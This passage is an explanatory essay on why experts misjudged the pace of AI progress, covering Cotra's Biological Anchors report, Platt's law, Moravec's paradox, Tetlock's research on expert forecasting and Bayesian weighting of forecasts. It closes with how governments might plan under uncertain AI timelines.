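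Even people who accepted scaling could get the dates wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report, Biological Anchors, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then how soon developers would have that much. Her median estimate was about 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) judges that she was right about scaling but her date was about twenty years too late. That judgment compares her date with current forecasts, because human-level AI has not arrived.

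Cotra had tracked "effective" computation, which rises both when developers buy more hardware and when better algorithms get more out of it. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it has grown about 10.7-fold. Over five years the difference is enormous:

3.6⁵ ≈ 600 and 10.7⁵ ≈ 140,000

Cotra was close on spending and the price of chips. Most of her error came from algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. She had based her figure mainly on one paper about image recognition, then lowered it because she thought narrow tests were easier to optimize than general ability. She had said that this was the part she had studied least.

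Her error complicates Sutton's lesson, because ideas mattered a great deal. But they were ways to get more out of deep learning, while the skeptics had expected ideas that would replace or at least supplement it.

Yudkowsky warned in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) that an estimate of this kind would give too late a date. He argued that researchers look for the easiest route, so if the known one would take until 2050, they have three decades to find a shorter one. Current forecasts suggest he was right about the date, but he expected the shortcut to be a new kind of method. So far, researchers have instead advanced faster along the known route than Cotra expected.

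### Always thirty years away

Another explanation is that the dates were never real estimates. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is that forecasters put human-level AI about thirty years away whatever the current year. It began as a joke about optimists. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and acknowledged Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years.

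Thirty years is a comfortable forecast to make. Alexander notes that it is soon enough to interest listeners, who may live to see the outcome, but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired. The forecaster also doesn't have to say which current project could succeed soon, or name an obstacle that nobody can ever overcome.

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone slipped about half as far as the law predicts, but the change varied widely between tasks.

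| Milestone | Years away in 2016 | Years away in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 5 |
| Handle telephone banking | 6 | 5 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 10 | 10 |
| Write a best-selling story | 30 | 10 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 5 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 15 |

The first three rows are close to what Platt's law predicts. The last three are far from it because the distance shrank by much more than the six years that had passed. Researchers had evidently noticed progress in writing and mathematics and moved their dates earlier, but not by enough.

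Forecasts of human-level AI don't follow the law closely either. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the same question again. The group's combined forecast had moved 14 years in just over three, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this could be chance. In separate, larger samples the forecast moved only from 2058 to 2060, and the definition had changed slightly between the surveys.

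Older predictions give the law limited support. In a study Brooks had cited, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions and found that they were most often for 15 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reports errors in part of that study's analysis and finds only weak evidence that people habitually say about twenty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, adds that the median answer in the 1972 survey of computer scientists was fifty years, longer than in almost any survey since.

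Yudkowsky used the law against Cotra's report, whose median of 2050 was exactly thirty years away. In his imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy, he jokes that the figure for algorithmic progress must be what let the model arrive so neatly at thirty years. That figure turned out to be badly wrong. Cotra had given reasons for it, so nobody can show that she was influenced by wanting a respectable answer, but a model with one poorly known input leaves room for such influence.

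If researchers tended to answer in round numbers, that would produce much of the observed pattern without any bias against AI. In 2016, their median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, including writing simple Python programs, assembling any Lego set and winning a 5-kilometer race on two legs. Anyone who gives the same date for such different tasks will predict the first ones AI achieves too late and the last ones too early. AI wrote the programs in about five years, but in 2023 neither Levermore nor Alexander could find a robot that did either of the other two tasks. Round numbers don't explain the largest errors, which were in mathematics, because the researchers had expected mathematics to take much longer than everything else.

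### Correcting for hype

LeCun compared AI research to driving in fog toward a brick wall because he knew that earlier waves of enthusiasm had ended badly. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied those waves for Open Philanthropy, concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

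By the mid-1970s most researchers had learned to be careful. Among the published forecasts Muehlhauser examined, only three made between 1971 and 1992 gave a date for human-level AI. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about "expert systems", programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job. Senior researchers still tried to restrain expectations, and in 1984 they held a panel to warn of an "AI winter" if hopes rose too high. Its chairman, Drew McDermott, said they could prevent one by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

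Researchers who had absorbed this lesson would naturally play down AI when reporters called. They also had a practical reason to do so, since a broken promise can lose a whole field its funding, while excessive caution rarely does much harm. AI Impacts had expected experts to predict dates that were too early, because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and bold predictions are more likely to be published. It estimated that the first effect alone might make experts' dates about twenty years too early. A reader who added twenty years to the skeptics' dates in 2015 to correct for this would have ended up even further from what people expect now.

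The history was also less damning than people remembered. In one of the most famous failed predictions, Simon claimed in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In another, a 1970 Life magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains other clear errors. So the field had had only one long period of excessive hope about human-level AI, which is little evidence that such hopes generally fail.

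Skeptics also made mistakes by stating the limits of current methods too broadly. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the time, and Muehlhauser, who expected to find the attack weak, was impressed by how much of it was right. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Chollet made a similar mistake half a century later when he dropped the word "current" from his claim about deep learning.

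Distrust of hype served skeptics well on heavily hyped subjects, such as the driverless taxis that car companies were promising within a few years and newspapers' predictions that robots would take half of all jobs. But hardly anyone in 2015 was promising a program that could hold a conversation and write software. Skeptics had little hype to correct for there, and the same distrust led them to dismiss something that was about to happen.

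### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks people find easy are often harder for computers than tasks people find difficult. For example, a computer can more easily match an adult at checkers than a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Most people need years of training to prove a theorem but only a few minutes to learn to fold a shirt, so they may wrongly expect theorems to be harder for a machine too. The usual explanation for the paradox is that evolution has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing the difficulty, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work.

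Simon anticipated part of this in 1960. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage over machines in jobs done in rough, irregular surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 mostly ranked tasks by how hard people find them, which explains their largest errors better than anything else does. They put laundry and Lego within ten years, and a best-selling story and the two mathematical milestones at least thirty years away. Moravec's paradox would have suggested putting laundry and Lego much later. AI has since done the mathematics, and nobody has clearly shown that a robot can do the laundry or Lego task to the survey's standard.

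The same explanation doesn't work for the best-known skeptics. Oren Etzioni said in 2014 that what an average child finds easy would stay extremely difficult for AI, and Brooks had spent decades on robots that struggled with ordinary rooms. Both were reasoning along the lines of Moravec's paradox, and both were right about physical tasks. But a child also finds it easy to talk and to work out what "it" refers to in a sentence, and machines learned to do that quickly. The paradox also fails for object recognition, which is one of the oldest skills in nature but was among deep learning's first successes. How easily machines learn a skill seems to depend more on how much data is available than on how old the skill is.

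### Were they just unlucky?

In all of these explanations, somebody made a mistake. The rival view is that nobody could have foreseen the breakthrough in language models, not even a perfectly calibrated forecaster. This view fits the pattern of errors well. The same models also do programming and mathematics, so a single surprise about language models would have made predictions in those fields wrong too, without affecting predictions about robots and most jobs.

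Track records are poor at settling the matter. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening, which would take 50 years to occur on average. Take the chance as 2% every year, and suppose the event comes in the 50th. For 49 years, a person who says 0% has a perfect record and a person who correctly says 2% looks slightly worse. After the event, their total squared errors are

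- 2% every year: 49 × 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.98
- 0% every year: 49 × 0² + 1² = 1.00

A forecaster who was right all along ends up only slightly ahead of the others. Sempere also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a long period of slow technological change. If so, expecting slow change could have been reasonable for decades, even though it failed once change sped up.

Errors that run in the same direction suggest bias rather than bad luck. By mid-2023, the 2016 group's forecasts for the 32 milestones had been too early about as often as too late, which suggests no general bias. The 2022 group's errors all ran one way, and eight milestones arrived before the dates by which it had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated group would see eight or more of the 32 arrive that early only about 1% of the time. But ChatGPT reached five at once, so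 they were not independent and the true probability is higher. Even so, bad luck can't explain why the group gave wrong dates for milestones that had already been reached.

If forecasters were just unlucky, their errors shouldn't keep going in the same direction after they have had time to learn from them. On some tests people did learn. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But in mathematics people kept guessing too low, from the 2021 contest on the MATH test to the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. Bad luck is therefore a reasonable excuse for not foreseeing language models in 2015, but it doesn't excuse underestimating them nearly as well after several years of evidence.

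Experiments could separate the other causes. Before asking for any dates, researchers could have a random half of survey respondents list what their field could not do five years earlier. If this half then gave earlier dates than the rest, that would support Yudkowsky's claim about present tools. To test whether experts know too little about the leading projects, researchers could compare forecasts made at the same time by people inside and outside those projects. Comparing experts' confidential probabilities with their public statements would show how much they adjust what they say to restrain hype.

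In a reply to Aird, one reader wrote that the debate would look very different if everyone knew that Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars meant a 10% chance, but doubted that experts' real figures were anywhere near that high. Most of the skeptics whom reporters quoted never gave a figure, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident or had sensible doubts that they expressed too strongly.

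## How much weight should experts' forecasts of AI get?

Psychologists have tested how well experts in politics, medicine and many other fields predict events. Their results help show which forecasts by AI researchers deserve trust.

### Tetlock's political experts

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people whose work involved predicting political and economic events. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists who made some 28,000 predictions. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each one was.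 WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a total of 82,000 predictions, about three times as many, probably because it counts each outcome separately.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

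In Tetlock's study, experts' style of thinking explained who forecast well, while their qualifications and political views did not. The "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, were far more likely than the others to call something "certain" or "impossible", and they did worse than random guessing. The "foxes", who drew on many ideas and often said "maybe", did modestly better than random guessing. Tetlock adds that the media prefer hedgehogs because a confident story makes better television. Reporters in the 2010s may also have favored confident AI researchers, in which case the most quoted forecasts were not the field's best.

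According to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock was too hard on experts. The objection has some merit, because the random guesser chose among three sensible outcomes that Tetlock had already defined, and somebody who knew nothing about economics would not have known that 1.75% and 3.25% were reasonable cutoffs. But it is harder to explain why experts failed to beat a prediction of "more of the same", and technology forecasters have also failed to beat simple trends.

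### Regular surroundings and quick feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people can trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those clues through practice and feedback. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that expert intuition is often wrong, and he and Gary Klein, who had shown that it can be remarkably good, mostly agreed despite expecting not to.

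Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though they could not at first explain how. Stock traders fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any reliable public clue about its future.

An expert's confidence does not show whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he could foresee how each would perform, and he kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

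Ten-year forecasts of AI only partly meet the first condition. Computing power and spending have followed fairly steady trends, but nobody has found a reliable way to tell when a new method will work. Kahneman and Klein call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible" because accidents can change the course of history. Accidents matter less in AI than in politics because several laboratories usually pursue the same idea, and if one fails another may succeed.

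The forecasts clearly fail the second condition. In ten years, a weather forecaster who makes one prediction a day learns the results of about 3,650, while a researcher who makes a ten-year prediction about AI learns the result of one. By then, the methods may have changed so much that the lesson no longer applies.

Working with AI every day doesn't make up for this unless somebody measures the results. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers worked with and without AI tools. The tools made them 19% slower, yet they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. If skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work, experience alone is weak support for a forecast about the whole field.

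Expertise is also uneven within one job. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors are good at checking unpaid bills but worse at spotting fraud, and that weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. AI researchers get fast feedback about what their current systems can do, and the skeptics were usually right about that. Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter accurately described the faults of existing language programs, but erred when they said or implied how long those faults would last. Rodney Brooks was better placed to predict the progress of robot hands, because he had built robots for decades and hands changed slowly.

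That fit is encouraging, but it is easier to find once the results are known. The two conditions also apply only to intuition. Readers should judge a forecast based on an explicit calculation by its inputs, which they can check even if the forecaster has never had any feedback.

### The Dartmouth founders and Hubert Dreyfus

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed AI forecasting using the psychologist James Shanteau's list of what makes experts reliable, which includes repetition, feedback and problems that can be split into parts. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive has almost none of these features. In the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala had already studied, experts' dates varied about as much as everyone else's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years.

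Their most useful comparison is between the founders of the field and one of its first critics. In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where ten people would study artificial intelligence for two months. They hoped for "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Few experts were better qualified. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. Their proposal split the problem into parts and discussed several of the difficulties. But Rochester's computer had about 9 kilobytes of memory, and the problems took decades longer than they had hoped.

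The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field's methods in 1965, had no background in AI. He compared the field to alchemy and predicted that its optimism would fade. He named specific obstacles, such as the ambiguity of language and the way people use context to resolve it. For decades he looked much more accurate than AI's founders. But he also suggested that computers might be near their limit, and that progress would eventually require non-digital machines.

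Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had completed any of the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. But digital computers now use language well, solve problems that defeated generations of mathematicians, and do some of the work of improving AI. The founders correctly predicted what computers could eventually do but expected it too soon. Dreyfus understood why it would take so long, but he set the limit on what computers could do too low. Someone making plans in 1965 should therefore have listened to Dreyfus about the next 20 years but to the founders about the next 60.

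This doesn't mean that outsiders are generally better guides. Armstrong and colleagues think that most outsiders' predictions fail, and that people in 1965 had good reasons to doubt Dreyfus. People still discuss him partly because he was right about so much. But a reader at the time could have noticed that many of his claims were specific enough to check. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest imagining that a prediction came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If a reader's opinion of the prediction changes, they are relying on the name rather than the argument.

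Armstrong and colleagues also tested Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". That is respectable for a detailed ten-year forecast. But a review that Kurzweil had commissioned counted 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, as correct. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the computing trends he relied on deserve more trust than his personal judgment. The gap between the two scores is also a reason to have outside judges assess Brooks's predictions, which he grades himself.

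Psychologists have found a similar advantage for explicit rules elsewhere. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the same reasoning every time. AI researchers are inconsistent too, giving very different dates for automating all tasks and automating all occupations. It may therefore be better to ask them about inputs, such as how fast algorithms are improving, and calculate the date from their answers. Ajeya Cotra's report shows that such a calculation can still go badly wrong, but critics were able to find the number that caused the error.

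### What "not within ten years" is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far an expert's statement should change somebody's mind. Suppose an expert says that something will not happen within ten years. Then

P(happens | expert says no) = P(no | happens) × P(happens) / [P(no | happens) × P(happens) + P(no | does not happen) × P(does not happen)]

Here "no" means that the expert says the event will not happen. How much weight a "no" should get depends on how often the expert says it about events that happen and about events that don't, so an expert who says it about everything provides no information. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and in every row the listener starts by giving the event a 50% chance.

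| Expert says no when it will not happen | Expert says no when it will happen | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 18% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

In the middle row, for example, the estimate is (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.40. All three experts are right 90% of the time about things that do not happen. They differ only in how often they fail to predict things that do happen, and a list of their correct negative predictions would not show this difference.

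The 2016 survey of researchers gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. By Patrick Levermore's count, 10 of its 32 milestones had happened by early 2023. The researchers had given less than an even chance to 6 of those 10, and to 18 of the 22 that had not happened. If "less than an even chance" counts as a "no", they said no to 60% of the milestones that happened and 82% of those that did not. Someone who thought a milestone had a 50% chance and then heard a "no" should have lowered that only to about 42%. The sample is small and only about six and a half years had passed rather than ten, but the result is much closer to the middle row than to the first.

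Hearing the same forecast from several experts helps only if they have separate reasons for it. In the middle row, each "no" divides the odds by 1.5 (0.9/0.6). If five experts independently said no, even odds would be divided by about 7.6, leaving a 12% chance. But if all five were repeating one argument, such as that deep learning cannot handle common sense, the last four would add almost nothing, and the estimate would stay near 40%.

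A cautious expert's "yes" is more informative. The expert in the middle row says "yes" to 40% of the things that will happen and 10% of the things that won't, so a "yes" raises the estimate from 50% to 80%. This is a good reason to pay attention when somebody with a long record of caution, like Geoffrey Hinton, moves to a much earlier date, but not to treat the new date as exact.

### Rules that people draw from the record

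The easiest rule to defend is to discount claims that a method can never do something. François Chollet made such a claim about deep learning and programming, and Marcus came close to making one about common sense. Both were proved wrong within a few years, and Dreyfus had made a similar mistake about digital computers. Tetlock's finding about people who say "impossible" also supports this rule. The rule needs an exception for limits that follow from well-tested science. Armstrong and colleagues note that the conservation of energy correctly predicts that every perpetual motion machine will fail, but none of the skeptics had a comparable law for neural networks.

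Experts who can name an obstacle deserve more trust about whether it exists than about how long it will last. Dreyfus on ambiguity, Brooks on robot hands and the Go programmers on judging a position all described real difficulties. But ambiguity held machines back for about half a century, while DeepMind solved the Go problem less than two years after the programmers had explained it. A better guide to how long an obstacle will last is how much progress people have made against it recently and how hard they have tried. Robot hands had improved little in 40 years despite serious effort, whereas hardly anyone had trained a large network to use common sense when Marcus declared the problem out of reach.

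It is sensible to prefer forecasts with dates and probabilities because readers can check them and correct for a forecaster's habits. Such forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. Hinton's dated forecast about radiologists and Eliezer Yudkowsky's about nanotechnology were both badly wrong. But someone who knows that a group's 90% usually means 70% can still use its forecasts, while "decades away" is too vague to correct in this way. Gardner and Tetlock would go further and have both sides of a policy debate state in advance what result would make them say "I was wrong".

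Averaging across groups is a good default. Sarma and colleagues find no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers, who know the subject, against superforecasters, who know how to forecast. For squared errors, the benefit of averaging follows an exact rule:

error of the average = average error − variance of the forecasts

Averaging forecasts reduces the errors that differ between people, but not the ones they share. If one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 80%, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Their average forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. In the bet on whether AI would win a mathematics olympiad gold medal, Paul Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Using 16% for Yudkowsky, their squared errors average 0.776, and their average forecast of 12% has a squared error of 0.774. Averaging barely helped because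 both forecasts were too low, and most other forecasters also underestimated AI in mathematics.

An average can also hide wide disagreement. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower. Readers who see only the middle figure might think experts are moderately confident, even though many hold strong, opposing views.

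The last rule, to separate what AI can do from how widely people use it, has the best record. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed mainly because he ignored this distinction. People who expected few job losses by now were mostly right, even when they underestimated the technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that forecasters often mix up: the first system with an ability, its wide use, and visible effects on society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

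The delays between a technology becoming available, being widely used, and changing the economy vary greatly. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Signing up for a chatbot is far easier than rebuilding a factory, so ChatGPT's fast adoption is weak evidence of how soon AI will change the economy. AI researchers have direct knowledge only of what AI can do, so their forecasts of its adoption and economic effects deserve less weight than their forecasts of its capabilities.

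### The case against overcorrecting

Forecasters have already moved their dates for AI earlier. If they have corrected fully for their past mistakes, then using the skeptics' record to move every forecast earlier again will make the dates too early.

Past underestimates also came from particular subjects, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. For now, AI's unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about open-ended work such as managing a company than about other subjects with checkable answers.

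Hinton's forecast of "no sooner than 2070" could be wrong only if human-level AI came early. Many of the best-known forecasts now would be wrong if AI develops too slowly, such as Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Some forecasters with short timelines have already moved their dates later. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030. They consider this a healthy response to evidence and point out that 2030 is still much earlier than most forecasts made five years before.

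Experts' motives have changed too. In 2015 a researcher could protect the field by calming people down. Today the head of an AI company who says that human-level AI is close may also be helping to raise money, and a researcher who warns of it may run an organization that exists to prevent it. Neither fact makes them wrong, but by Bayes' rule a habit of saying "soon" makes a forecast weaker evidence, just as a habit of saying "never" does. As another illustration, if somebody predicts success 90% of the time when it is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't, their prediction of success should raise an estimate of 50% only to 60%.

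Tetlock observes, in line with Amara's law, that people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If AI follows that pattern, forecasts for the next two years are more likely to be too bold than forecasts for the next twenty. Recent test results don't fit the pattern well, because people underestimated many that were only a year or two away. Forecasts about driverless cars and jobs fit it much better, so Tetlock's observation is most useful for predictions about AI's effects on the world.

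The best response to a record of underestimates is therefore to widen the range of dates, not just move it earlier. Someone who used to expect human-level AI between 2050 and 2080 has good reason to include the 2030s, but those underestimates aren't a good reason to drop the 2050s.

### How policy should use the forecasts

As a young statistician in the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow found that the US Army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. Gardner and Tetlock write that his superiors already knew, but told him that the commanding general needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". Governments planning for AI similarly have to decide what to do before anyone can show which predicted dates are right.

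The reliability of experts' forecasts matters most when deciding on expensive precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if powerful AI arrived within ten years. It is worth buying if the chance of that is above 10%. In the earlier example, an expert's "no" lowered the chance from 50% to either 40% or 18%, so the precaution is worth buying in both cases. If it cost $3 billion, the chance would have to be above 30%, and the decision would depend on how reliable the expert was.

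Sarma and colleagues argue in a 2026 review for RAND that governments should prepare for a range of scenarios, just as defense planners prepare for a war they think unlikely. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked. The researchers rate specific dates for human-level AI as a weak signal. They give more weight to the growth of computing power and investment, and to the fact that forecasts made by several methods have all moved earlier. They most favor preparations that would be useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical staff and building the means to test AI systems.

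They also time each policy according to the kind of evidence it needs. Security measures should take effect as soon as a dangerous ability exists, because a model that can help somebody design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. Help for workers can wait until the effects on jobs are measurable, but governments have to set up the programs in advance. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

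Planning for human-level AI to arrive early can do harm that is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could favor large companies over small ones, restrict open research and block useful products, and nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. They do not think the size of a possible disaster can justify every precaution. They also acknowledge that many of the preparations in their own plan would not be ready in time if the forecasters who expect human-level AI within one to four years are right.

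Kapoor and colleagues give forecasts of AI's abilities a smaller role. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will set the pace of change. They therefore want to study what slows AI's effects and which of those obstacles should be removed. Even if AI designs new drugs quickly, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. They also want to measure how far AI can automate AI research, instead of assuming that it will or won't.

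On safety, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on training the models to behave well or on keeping them away from bad actors. They want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm when other protections fail, which they call the most neglected defense. They have a reason to stress the neglect, because their article announces a new research organization with this agenda. But the idea has support from other kinds of forecasting. Nobody can predict the date of an earthquake, and Gardner and Tetlock point out that one in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 181 people in 2011, while a somewhat larger one in Haiti had killed hundreds of thousands the year before. They attribute the difference to how New Zealand had built its infrastructure.

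Under both approaches, governments should not rely on a single date. The approaches differ most on how much time governments will have after a new ability appears. If organizations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, governments should have years to adapt schools, hospitals and labor laws. Some forecasters reviewed by Sarma and colleagues think very capable AI could remove those delays by solving the practical problems that slow its adoption. No existing system is capable enough to test this. Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right, slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because one person can misuse a dangerous model without waiting for organizations to adopt it.
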